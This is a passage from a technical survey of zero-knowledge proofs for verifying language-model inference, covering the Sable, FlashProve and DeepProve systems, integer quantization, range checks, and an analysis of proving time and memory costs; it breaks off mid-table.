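Subtracting M from every score does not change the softmax, because it divides the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. It keeps every exponential at or below 1, so the outputs need only a small range. It also completes the proof that M is the largest score. If some score s were larger than M, M − s would be negative, and the table has no rows for negative inputs.

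In the example above, the lookups for distances 0, 2, 1 and 2 gave 8, 1, 3 and 1. They sum to 13, so the fractions are about 0.62, 0.08, 0.23 and 0.08. The exact softmax is 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08. Sable's table has 1,024 steps instead of eight, so its errors are much smaller.

### Range checks for rounding

Suppose the model has to divide 10 by 4 and round halves up, which gives c = 3. The prover computes c in the ordinary way and then proves with one range check that 10 + 2 − 4c is 0, 1, 2 or 3. For c = 3 the expression is 0. For c = 2 it is 4, and for c = 4 it is −4, so both wrong answers fail. To divide any number a by 2^k, the prover shows that

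0 ≤ a + 2^(k−1) − 2^k · c < 2^k.

Only one integer c satisfies this condition in ordinary arithmetic, but other values also satisfy it modulo 97. For example, if c = 27, then 4c = 108 ≡ 11 (mod 97), and 10 + 2 − 11 = 1, which is in the allowed range. A dishonest prover could pass off 27 as the rounded quotient of 10 and 4. A second range check prevents this by requiring c to lie between −12 and 12, so that 4c cannot wrap around 97 and only c = 3 passes. Sable's prover makes both checks for each number it rounds this way.

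Normalization needs similar care. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models use RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm that divides each row by the square root of its mean square. Sable's prover adds up the squares, writes the sum as a power of two times a number between 2^14 and 2^16, and looks up the inverse square root of that number. If the sum is 130,050, the correct form is 2^2 × 32,512, with a remainder of 2. But Sable does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or 2,130,706,433, and 130,050 × 2^14 exceeds that prime by 32,767. A dishonest prover could claim that the sum is 2^−14 × 32,767, or about 2, and the equation would still hold in the field. The normalized row would then be about 255 times too large, before any later limit on its entries. Sable has an extra range check to rule this out. Solberg also reports that, during development, a randomized search found false values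 that passed an earlier version of the rounding step, which lacked one of its present bounds.

### From floating point to integers

All of this assumes that the model already uses integers. A prover could instead prove each floating-point operation, including its rounding. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) compared the two approaches in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, using the seven large multiplications by weight matrices in one of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 transformer blocks. For a single token, they estimated that floating-point proofs would take 33.87 hours and measured 95.46 seconds for integer proofs. All 48 blocks would take about 67 days in floating point. The floating-point proofs also needed 73 to 139 times as much memory.

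The estimate of 33.87 hours is extrapolated from eight output columns of each product. The two times also come from different proof systems, so software differences may account for part of the gap. The gap is also large because a proof of a floating-point program has to cover aligning the exponents and rounding at each addition, and the sums in these products have 5,120 or 13,824 terms. An integer model adds the terms exactly and rounds once at the end.

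Building an integer model requires choosing scales. In Sable, the weights and the activations that enter a matrix product are integers from −127 to 127. The weights in a column usually share one scale, a power of two, and the activations in a row share another. Neither scale changes along the dimension being summed, so the prover can sum the integer products first and then apply both scales in a single shift. It then requantizes the result, rounding it back to a few bits for the next matrix product.

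The scale for a row depends on the input, so the proof must also constrain the prover's choice of scale. For the row 1,000, −300 and 45, the smallest power of two that brings all three entries into range is 8, which gives 125, −37 and 6. A prover free to choose any divisor could use 1,024, which would turn the row into 1, 0 and 0 and lose nearly all the information in it. Sable's prover must therefore point to an entry that would not fit with the next smaller divisor. Here it points to 1,000, since 1,000/4 = 250 is out of range.

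The alternative is to fix the scales before any input arrives. Yoon and colleagues include this in their definition of quantization suited to zero-knowledge proofs, because choices that depend on the input add to the proof. They set the scales from a few sample texts and use them for every request. Sable's extra checks apply mostly to whole rows, so they add little work per number.

### Keeping every value below the prime

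An equation between field elements establishes the same equation between integers only if neither side can wrap around the prime. In Sable, range checks limit the inputs to every equation, and Solberg proves from these limits that both sides stay below the prime. He also proves that each operation has exactly one output that satisfies its checks. Together, these results mean that any set of intermediate values that passes the checks is the correct execution of the integer model, so the prover cannot choose among several nearly correct answers.

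The limits affect how the model itself computes attention. Each exponential can be as large as 1,024 and each value as large as 127, so over 16,384 tokens their products could add up to about 2.1 billion in either direction. In a 31-bit field, a positive sum that large can have the same representation as a negative one. Sable therefore adds the products in blocks of 4,096 tokens, which keeps each sum below 2^29, and rounds each block's sum before adding the results.

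The field size also limits precision. Sums of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers just fit into Sable's field, but with 16-bit integers the sums could reach 2^45. The prover would have to split each number over several field elements or use a larger field. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field. According to Solberg, zkLLM and zkGPT use primes large enough for one field element to hold any intermediate value.

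Where values do fit, using fewer bits saves almost no proving time. When Yoon and colleagues varied the precision of GPT-2's weights and activations between 8 and 16 bits, the time changed little because the number of operations and lookups stayed about the same. Table size also makes little difference until the tables become large. For the small version of GPT-2, a proof took about 103 seconds with tables of 2^16 rows for GELU and the softmax exponential. Tables of 2^8 rows made no real difference, but tables of 2^24 rows raised the time to 266 seconds.

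### How much accuracy the integer model loses

The integer model approximates the original, and its quality depends heavily on the precision used. In tests on nine language models, Yoon and colleagues found that reducing the precision of weights did much less harm than reducing the precision of activations. With 8-bit weights, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by less than about 20%. With 8-bit activations, it rose more than tenfold in most models, and most needed 12-bit or 14-bit activations to come close to the original.

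Tables can degrade the model even more. At one normalization step in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs in the sample texts ranged from 0 to about 65,461. A table of 2^16 evenly spaced entries has a gap of almost 1 between neighbors, and 66% of the inputs mapped to the entry for zero. Perplexity with such tables was about 1,500 times that of the same integer model with exact non-linear functions. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged only the normalization tables to 2^24 entries, the increase disappeared. Each enlarged table takes 64 MiB instead of 256 KiB.

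Sable avoids this problem with a much smaller table by first splitting off a power of two. Small and large inputs then get about the same relative precision, as they do in floating point. Solberg's method also loses far less accuracy with 8-bit activations than the fixed scales did. One likely reason is that each row has its own scale. Another is that his program rotates the activations with a random matrix before quantizing them, and adjusts the weights to match. This leaves the function unchanged but spreads unusually large activations over many entries, so they no longer force a coarse scale on everything else.

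On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B still has a perplexity 8.3% higher than the 16-bit original. Its highest-scoring next token (the greedy token) matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. Solberg traces about a third of the perplexity gap to the 8-bit queries and keys.

The integer versions of two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, do better on practical tests. They score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Part of the improvement comes from choosing better scales. Earlier scales left the keys with only about 2 useful bits out of 8 in most Qwen3 layers. Dividing precision better between queries and keys removed 53% of the perplexity gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% in Qwen3-32B, without making the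 proofs larger or slower.

According to figures that Solberg cites, FlashProve's greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These rates are lower than Sable's 13.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, but they are for a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, and FlashProve starts from a version whose weights someone else had already cut to 4 bits. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks. Token agreement alone is hard to interpret because two tokens can have almost equal scores and serve equally well. The results on MMLU and GSM8K are better evidence that an integer model remains useful, though they cover only two kinds of task.

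### Serving the proved model

An honest provider must answer customers with the integer model itself. It cannot answer with its usual 16-bit model and run the integer version only to build the proofs, because a proof covers one exact reply. If two versions agreed on each token with a probability of 86.3%, independently of the others, they would produce the same 20-token reply only about 5% of the time. Real replies may be more predictable than Wikipedia text, but a single different token would still make the proof impossible.

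The original model's test results therefore do not automatically apply to the model that customers use. Solberg's proofs do not refer to the 16-bit original, and he argues that a provider must report the integer model's accuracy separately. On some inputs, an intermediate value also leaves its permitted range, so the integer model, unlike the original, has no defined output and an honest prover has to stop.

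Customers also need to know that the provider did not design the integer model to suit itself. Committing to the weights alone does not ensure this, because a provider could still change the model's behavior by choosing the exponential table or the scales. Solberg therefore uses a public registry to fix the tables and other constants along with the weights. For an open-weight model, anyone can check these entries by running the published conversion program, which takes less than four minutes on one graphics chip for Qwen2.5-32B. The program uses some floating-point arithmetic, so a few values may round differently on different hardware.

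Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to integer models because their output differs from that of the floating-point models providers serve. His system leaves the provider's software unchanged and checks that the rounding in each floating-point operation stays within set limits.

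## Proving a language model's whole reply

Suppose a customer sends a prompt to a provider that serves Qwen2.5-32B with proofs from Sable. The provider has already published its commitments to the integer model in the public registry. Each request then goes through five steps:

1. The customer's software cuts the prompt into tokens, picks a random 256-bit number (the nonce), and sends both to the provider.
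2. The provider runs the integer model one token at a time, as usual, and returns the reply. The customer can read it right away, because the proof can follow later.
3. To build the witness, the provider runs the model once more over the prompt and the reply together, as if they were a single text.
4. The prover commits to the witness and proves the layers from last to first, using sumcheck for the matrix products and lookups for most other steps. It then opens the commitments at the points where the sumchecks ended.
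5. The customer's software compares the commitments with the registry, recomputes the challenges and checks the proof.

The statement being proved has five parts: the weight commitment, a decoding policy, the prompt, the reply and the nonce. The decoding policy sets how randomly the model picks tokens, how long a reply may be and which tokens end it. Solberg points out that the customer must receive every token the model read. Many providers put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's text. If a Sable provider kept these instructions secret, its proof would cover a different prompt from the one the customer knows, and the customer's software would reject it.

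For a text of 16,384 tokens, the prover commits to a witness of about 6 × 10^11 field elements, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Sable therefore handles one layer at a time and goes through the model twice. On the first pass, the prover computes each layer's values and commits to them. It cannot start the proof yet, because the challenges come from a hash that covers the commitments for every layer. On the second pass, it works backward from the last layer and recomputes the values it did not keep.

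### From image classifiers to language models

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) traces the first proofs for neural networks. Early work used older, slower proof systems or methods specific to one kind of network, such as the convolutional networks that classify images. In 2022, Daniel Kang and colleagues extended proofs to networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard photo collection for testing image classifiers. They followed the example of ezkl, a toolkit that compiles a network into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system.

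A general-purpose system can prove any computation, but it does not automatically exploit the regular structure of matrix products. Zhaohui Wang reports in *NanoZK* (2026) that ZKML, a later compiler for Halo2, took about an hour on a CPU for a model the size of GPT-2. Systems built around sumcheck are much faster. In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an A100, a data-center graphics chip. In 2025, zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, took 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 on a CPU.

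Neither zkGPT nor zkLLM covers a whole reply. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM as limited to parts of the computation such as softmax. Solberg gives zkLLM more credit, for proofs of models with up to 13 billion parameters, but notes that both systems approximate the non-linear functions without specifying exactly how the served model rounds. Their proofs may therefore apply to a slightly different function from the one that chose the customer's tokens.

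### One pass for all the tokens

A provider could prove a reply one token at a time, but this would repeat most of the work. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the first proof would cover a pass over 1,000 tokens, the second a pass over 1,001, and so on up to 1,499. Together the 500 proofs would cover 624,750 token positions. This total grows roughly with the square of the reply's length.

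Ordinary serving programs avoid the repetition by keeping the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory. A proof could do the same, but it would have to show that everything the model read from memory matched what it had stored there. Gailly and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding as well.

DeepProve instead checks the finished reply. In these language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the scores at any position do not depend on later text. One pass over the prompt and the first 499 reply tokens therefore produces all 500 sets of scores that the model used to write the reply. The pass leaves out the 500th token because the model never takes it as input. The proof covers this single pass of 1,499 positions, about 417 times fewer than the separate proofs would cover. It also shows that each reply token is the right choice given the scores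 at the position before it.

This is enough to catch a changed token anywhere in the reply. If a provider replaced the 200th token, the 199 tokens before it would still be genuine, so the pass would produce the genuine scores for that position. Under greedy decoding, the replacement would not be the highest-scoring token, so the proof would fail there regardless of the tokens after it.

A single pass also shares the work on the weights among all the tokens. In sumcheck, the prover goes through every weight in each matrix to combine the matrix's columns into one list. The largest matrices in the layers of Qwen2.5-32B have about 142 million weights each. One proof goes through them once, while 500 separate proofs would go through them 500 times.

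Gailly and colleagues measured proving speeds of about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. They report that this is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. At 86 tokens per minute, a 500-token reply would take about six minutes to prove. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the proof among several machines raised the proving speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

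### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on November 2, 2026. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other institutions, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model that zkLLM proved.

Each token uses only 16.15 billion of these parameters, because Maverick is a mixture of experts. Some of its layers have many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router scores each expert and sends the token to the one with the highest score. The prover has to show that the router chose correctly without revealing the choice, since a customer who knew which expert handled each token would learn something about the router's weights. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI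 model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the proof reveals nothing about the weights, so it cannot reveal the routing either.

Sumcheck and lookups offer a general way to prove a secret choice. Suppose the router's scores for three experts are 3, 7 and 5. The prover commits to the list (0, 1, 0), proves that each entry is 0 or 1, and proves that the entries add up to 1. Multiplying this list by the scores gives 7, and range checks show that 7 − 3, 7 − 7 and 7 − 5 are not negative. For the matrix product, the prover treats the experts' weights as one large stack with an additional index e for the expert:

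output(s) = Σ choice(e) · A(k) · B(e, k, s), summed over all experts e and all k.

Only the terms for the chosen expert are nonzero. But sumcheck ends with a claim about the whole stack at a random point, and the weights of all three experts contribute to the value there. The verifier therefore sees the same kind of opening whichever expert the router chose, and masks hide the values. The zeros also let the prover skip most of the multiplications. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prover's work in FlashProve grows with the roughly 17 billion active parameters, not with all 400 billion.

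The provider commits to the weights before serving any requests, which takes about 39 minutes according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Each client then downloads 6.5 MB once and 18.78 MB for every proof. The prover runs on one H100, Nvidia's data-center chip from 2022, with 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of ordinary memory. At four bits each, Maverick's weights take up about 200 GB, far more than the chip's 80 GB, so the program loads them one layer at a time.

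The prover handles more tokens per second when it batches requests. Razzaq reports 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. A batch of 64 reached 123.31, but FlashProve's developers consider that size unreliable on an 80 GB chip. A batch of 24 takes about 221 seconds, so each customer waits almost four minutes, but each request uses only about nine seconds of the chip's time. According to Constantin, only one earlier system had proved Maverick, and it took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

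Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on a single thread. The small difference suggests that most of the verifier's steps have to run one after another. The verifier doesn't need a GPU.

Proving takes far more computing than serving. The developers compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per chip, proofs took about 72 times as long on average and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Song identifies the baseline as prefill, which uses a chip more efficiently than decoding, so the overhead would be lower for requests with long replies.

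### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. Under its default policy, the proof covers only one new token, the highest-scoring continuation of that text, and treats all the other tokens as given. A dishonest provider could therefore use a cheaper model to write the first 499 tokens of a reply, feed them to the model it committed to as input, and obtain a valid proof for the 500th.

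The 110 tokens per second include every token that passes through the model. Under the default policy, customers who send a batch of 24 requests receive 24 checked tokens in 221 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply against a looser rule than greedy choice. Such a rule can accept honest replies that do not always use the highest-scoring token, but it also leaves a dishonest provider some freedom at every position. Neither policy proves that the provider sampled tokens at random with the right probabilities. A provider can also cut a reply short, and the verifier will accept it as complete.

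The weight commitment also works for only a limited number of batches, which Solberg gives as 688,127, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. The limit probably exists because every proof reveals the values at some random positions in the same encoded weights. A prover can hide the weights by adding random numbers to the list of weights before encoding it, but this works only until verifiers have seen as many positions as there are random numbers.

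One H100 would need almost five years to prove that many full-length requests, but a service with 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in under two days. The provider could then spend another 39 minutes making a new commitment with fresh random numbers. Customers could not tell from the new commitment alone that it contains the same weights, so the provider would have to prove that too.

Anthropic's model Claude helped write FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the developers proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, and it gave the same result as the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec adds that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them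 by hand.

The prover itself has no formal proof of correctness. A bug in it should not let a false statement pass, because soundness depends only on the verifier. But a bug could leak the weights, because the prover adds the masks that hide them.

### Sable

Sable's proofs cover every token of a reply, including tokens sampled at random. The provider must not choose the randomness, or it could pick whichever sampled reply it preferred. Sable derives a seed by hashing the customer's nonce with the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding policy. Another hash turns the seed and each token's position into a random number between 0 and 2^30 − 1.

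To sample a token, the integer model looks up a whole-number weight for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are three tokens with weights 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10. The model multiplies the random number by 10, divides by 2^30 and rounds down, which might give 6. Results from 0 to 4 select the first token, 5 to 7 the second, and 8 or 9 the third, so the model must choose the second token. The prover shows that the random number falls in the range for the token it returned. In the real model, the most probable token has a weight of 4,096. Any token less than about 1/8,192 as probable as that one gets a weight of zero, so the model can never sample it.

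The provider could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a nonce that leads to a reply the provider likes. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt, or send nonces only to providers that have committed to answering. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because the nonce does not affect the reply.

Sable also proves that the reply ended where it should. The last token must be a stop token or bring the reply to its maximum length, and no earlier token may be a stop token. Without this rule, a valid reply cut off at any point would also count as valid.

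Solberg proved the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds, using one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, an Nvidia workstation chip. A 16,384-token text took 398 seconds, and attention made up about half of the work. Proving four 4,096-token texts together took 253 seconds, less than four separate proofs would take. But the verifier of a combined proof needs to see every prompt and reply in it, so a provider cannot combine requests from different customers without showing them each other's data.

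Proving 4,096 tokens took 121.8 seconds for the newer Qwen3-32B. It still took 84.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token. Its proofs have to cover the router's scores and the choice of 8 experts out of 128 in every layer. The number of lookups also depends on the number of activations, which probably shrinks much less than the number of active weights.

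Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. This ratio isn't directly comparable to FlashProve's 72 to 94 times, because Solberg measured Sable against his own serving program for the integer model, while Anthropic measured FlashProve against vLLM. If Solberg's program is slower than vLLM, his ratio makes Sable look more efficient than it is.

A more direct comparison divides proving time by the number of tokens and active parameters. By this measure, Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long as Sable for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve. FlashProve achieves these times while hiding the weights, although its texts are shorter and so need proportionally less attention work. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM by the same measure, partly because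 it runs on newer hardware.

A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 MiB, and one CPU core can check it in 19 seconds. Because the proofs are this large and are not zero-knowledge, Solberg sees Sable as a tool for auditors of open-weight models.

| System and model | Tokens covered | Hidden from the verifier | Proving time | Proof size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Weights | 803 s | Under 200 kB | One A100 |
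| zkGPT, GPT-2 | One new token | Weights, if the prover adds masks | 21.8 s | — | 32-thread CPU |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | The whole reply | Weights | About 0.34 s per token | — | — |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens per request, with one checked by default | Weights and routing | 221 s for 24 requests | 18.78 MB per request | One H100, 24 CPU cores |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, including the whole reply | Nothing | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |

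### Building a proof from smaller proofs

The provider can also divide the computation and prove each piece separately. In NanoZK, Wang splits the model by layer. The provider commits to the activations at each boundary between layers and proves each layer. The verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Many processors can generate the proofs in parallel because no proof depends on another being finished. The attention and feed-forward parts of a layer each have a proof of about 3.5 kB, and a 12-layer model needs about 83 kB in total.

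Wang measured NanoZK only on narrow networks. A layer with activations of width 128 took 94.2 seconds on a CPU. At width 256, attention alone took 184.3 seconds, and a full layer needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory. For GPT-2, which has a width of 768, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers. The projection assumes the GPU would speed up the main operation by 15 to 30 times, so it is weaker evidence than the timings for zkGPT or DeepProve.

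*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the model more finely, with a separate proof method for each basic operation, such as a particular non-linear function. Developers can combine these methods to suit different models. Yang and colleagues report smaller proofs and faster verification than earlier complete systems. The prover and verifier don't need to exchange messages back and forth, as they do in the interactive protocols that the paper compares its operations with.

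With many separate proofs, the verifier has more to download and check as the model grows. Yunxiao Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, avoids this through recursion. The prover takes two proofs and produces a third, which shows that both pass the verifier's checks. It then merges the resulting proofs in pairs until only one remains, whose size does not depend on the size of the model.

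This design cuts large matrices into short segments and proves each segment separately. To check a product, it combines the rows and columns using powers of a random number, much as Freivalds' test does. For a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix of activations and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, this check needs on the order of 21 million constraints instead of 17 billion. The prover can also reuse its proofs about the weight matrix for later requests.

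Yunxiao Wang used the design to create ZK-DeepSeek, a whole-number version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Wang implemented provable versions of the model's matrix multiplication, normalization, softmax, SiLU activation function and selection of the highest router scores, along with the hashing that ties these operations to the committed weights. Wang describes the framework as "capable of supporting" 671 billion parameters, but this is a claim about how the method scales and does not establish that anyone has proved a full pass through DeepSeek-V3. FlashProve's result for Maverick is therefore the stronger evidence that proofs can reach models of this size.

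Solberg plans to use recursion to make Sable's proofs smaller and hide the weights. The prover would first build the same proof as now, then build a short zero-knowledge proof that Sable's verifier accepts the first one. The customer would receive only the short proof. The scheme would also need a commitment that hides the weights.

Most of the difficulty lies in proving the verifier's hash computations. Solberg reduced their number from 17.8 million to 4.2 million for a 4,096-token proof, and built a circuit that proves each one in about 2.8 microseconds. At that rate, the hashing would add about 12 seconds to the 92.5 that Sable now takes. But this circuit is only the first component of the recursive proof, and the others would add more time.

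## Where proving time, memory and money go

Even the fastest provers take far longer to prove a model's computation than the model takes to run. FlashProve takes at least 72 times as long. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own serving program and about 90 times as long as SGLang, a faster, widely used one. In Solberg's test, SGLang ran an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B in about 1.06 seconds on a text that takes Sable 92.5 seconds to prove.

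### Sources of the overhead

Part of the gap comes from the arithmetic. A graphics chip runs the model on its matrix units, but most provers instead use the chip's ordinary integer circuits, which handle 32 bits at a time. An element of a 256-bit field fills eight 32-bit words, so multiplying two elements by the schoolbook method takes 64 word multiplications, plus reducing the result modulo the prime. Small fields avoid most of this work. Sable commits to 31-bit numbers, but each of its sumcheck challenges consists of four such numbers, so multiplying two challenges takes 16 ordinary multiplications.

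The witness adds more work. A serving program can discard most intermediate values once the next step has used them, but a prover has to account for all of them, plus the extra values needed for lookups and range checks. When Qwen2.5-32B processes 4,096 tokens, Sable's prover commits to about 83 billion witness values, roughly 2.5 times the number of weights in the model. For 16,384 tokens, the witness has about 18 times as many values as there are weights.

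A hash-based prover must encode and hash all of these values. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement in which a high-end server CPU took 463 seconds to commit to 2^28 numbers, about 1.1 GB of data, and prove one evaluation. Sable's witness for 4,096 tokens is about 300 times larger, so a hash-based prover needs a graphics chip.

Because the witness doesn't fit in the chip's memory, the prover must either move it to ordinary memory and back or compute it again. Sable computes each layer's witness three times, taking about 42 milliseconds each time for 4,096 tokens. An earlier version made two more passes over the whole model to open the commitments. Removing those passes cut proving time by 8% to 12.5%.

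### Measurements on six provers

Xia and colleagues measured how six provers divide their time among these tasks. They ran most of the tests on Nvidia A100 chips, some with 40 GB of memory and one with 80 GB, and the rest on CPUs. They also timed seven kernels, the basic operations that take up most of a prover's time, such as hashing, encoding and rounds of sumcheck. The provers use different fields and prove different things, so the shares of time are more comparable than the times themselves.

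| Prover and task | Largest cost | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments | 35.9% |
| zkLLM, the same layer, 2,048 tokens | Computing the witness | 44.0% |
| VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step, 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | Opening commitments | 46.7% |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters | Lookups and sumchecks, timed together | 45–63% |
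| Expander, one transformer block | Sumchecks | 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, one feed-forward block | Making commitments | 56.3% |

No single task dominates in all of these systems. In zkLLM, doubling the length of the text changed which task took longest. The sixth prover, VeriDP, handles a form of private training on small networks and spends almost no time on commitments.

VeriLoRA, which proves steps of fine-tuning, shows most clearly how proving time grows with text length. For a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. This time stayed constant because the sumcheck protocol ends with a claim about each weight matrix at one random point, however many tokens pass through the matrix. Over the same range, the time to open the commitments to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds, and the time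 for the whole proof rose from 38 to 253 seconds. The share spent on the fixed weights therefore fell from 30% to less than 5%. A provider can spread this fixed time over more tokens by proving longer texts or larger batches.

The study includes no hash-based prover that handles a whole language model, so it omits FlashProve and Sable. Solberg profiled Sable separately, on proofs of eight layers. At both 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the pass that contains the sumchecks and lookups took about 64% of the time. Making the commitments and the final openings each took about half of the rest.

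Xia and colleagues compared commitment schemes on a single transformer block, using Expander. With a hash-based scheme, proving took 9.3 seconds instead of about 14, and verification took 2.4 seconds instead of about 6, but the proof was about seven times larger. The hash-based version also used a smaller field, which probably accounts for part of the speedup.

### Memory limits

Running out of memory usually makes a proof fail rather than slow down. Data movement took at most 8% of the proving time in the cases where Xia and colleagues could measure it. But proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens needed 45 GB by the prover's own count, too much for a 40 GB card. The proof finished in 327 seconds on the 80 GB card. Proving the same step for a 7-billion-parameter model used 39.9 GB at its peak.

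Memory use also depends on the size of the model's vocabulary and the number of tokens. DeepProve ran out of memory on the 40 GB card even with the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, because the model has a very large vocabulary and the prover has to commit to a list of numbers for every token in it. DeepProve also used 60 GB of ordinary memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024.

Sable processes one layer at a time, so its peak memory use depends mainly on the size of the largest layer and the length of the text. A 16,384-token proof uses 72 GiB on a 96 GB card. When Solberg tried 32,768 tokens, the card ran out of memory while computing the first layer's witness.

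### Faster software

To find out how much ordinary engineering could achieve, Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM and timed one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model:

- Keeping the prover running between stages, instead of restarting it, saved 2.3 seconds.
- Pippenger's method, which is normally a faster way to add up many multiples of curve points, added 1.3 seconds. It left the large openings unchanged and made the small ones a third slower.
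- Computing the witness in integers throughout added 2.2 seconds, although it had saved time on another server.
- Keeping intermediate values on the graphics chip, instead of writing them to disk, saved 1.3 seconds.

The proving time fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. The first change also shortened the total running time, including startup, by 18%. The public code they modified has a security flaw that lets a proof pass even after someone alters the weight values. Its times may therefore leave out work that a secure version would need.

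Despite this result, better software can still make provers faster. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens once took 133 seconds, and much of the delay came from the CPU issuing thousands of small commands for every layer. Solberg recorded the commands for one layer and had the graphics chip replay them for the others, which cut the time to 106 seconds. Later changes, most of which saved a few percent or less, cut it to about 92 seconds. Several other attempts made no difference or slowed the prover down.

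### Faster hardware

Suppose a kernel takes a share f of the proving time, and new hardware runs it s times faster. If nothing else changes, the proof as a whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. In zkLLM at 2,048 tokens, opening commitments took 25.5% of the time. A chip that opened them instantly would make the proof only 1.34 times faster.

Chimera, a 2026 system that Xia and colleagues review, shows the same effect in practice. It runs sumcheck on a graphics chip 7.96 times faster than before, but complete proofs are only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. The formula implies that sumcheck took about 24% to 45% of the original proving time. After the speedup, commitments became the slowest part.

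The seven kernels also have different bottlenecks. On the A100, the rate at which the chip can start integer instructions limits sumcheck, while memory speed limits encoding. In lookups, threads spend much of their time waiting for one another. Faster memory would therefore speed up encoding but do little for lookups.

Several groups have tried to use the idle matrix units for proving. These units multiply small numbers, so a program has to cut each field element into pieces. A 31-bit element splits into four 8-bit pieces, so multiplying two elements takes 16 small multiplications, which the units can do in bulk. TensorZKP, which also rewrites sumcheck and encoding as matrix products, reports running 36.2 times as fast as a graphics-chip program that does not use the matrix units. The tests used general benchmarks, not a neural network. The approach is attractive because AI companies already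 own chips with matrix units.

An integer model also lets the prover compute the witness with fast integer arithmetic. Sable's three rounds of recomputation take about eight seconds for 64 layers, or 9% of the proving time, compared with 44% for zkLLM's witness at 2,048 tokens.

FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, suit hashing because data can stream through them. Hirner and colleagues used an FPGA to make hash-based commitments up to 264 times faster than CPU software, but they first had to redesign the error-correcting code to avoid writing to random places in memory. The speedup for a complete proof system was 3.85 times.

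Custom chip designs have the largest reported speedups, but these depend heavily on the comparison. PipeSC, a design for sumcheck, is up to 2,756 times faster than one CPU library and about five times faster than a good GPU program. Of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three were tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional. None of the 20 centers on lookup arguments, and only one speeds up the witness computation. Within a few years, proof systems have moved from 256-bit to 31-bit numbers and from elliptic curves to hashing, so a chip built for one method could be out of date before it is ready.

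### An estimate for a large service

Suppose a service handles a trillion tokens a day, counting prompts and replies, and proves every request with FlashProve. Assume that its model has about as many active parameters as Llama 4 Maverick, that every request fills the 1,024-token limit, that requests arrive evenly through the day in batches of 24, and that no chip is ever idle or broken. Razzaq's figures for speed, memory and proof size then give the following totals.

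| Resource | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
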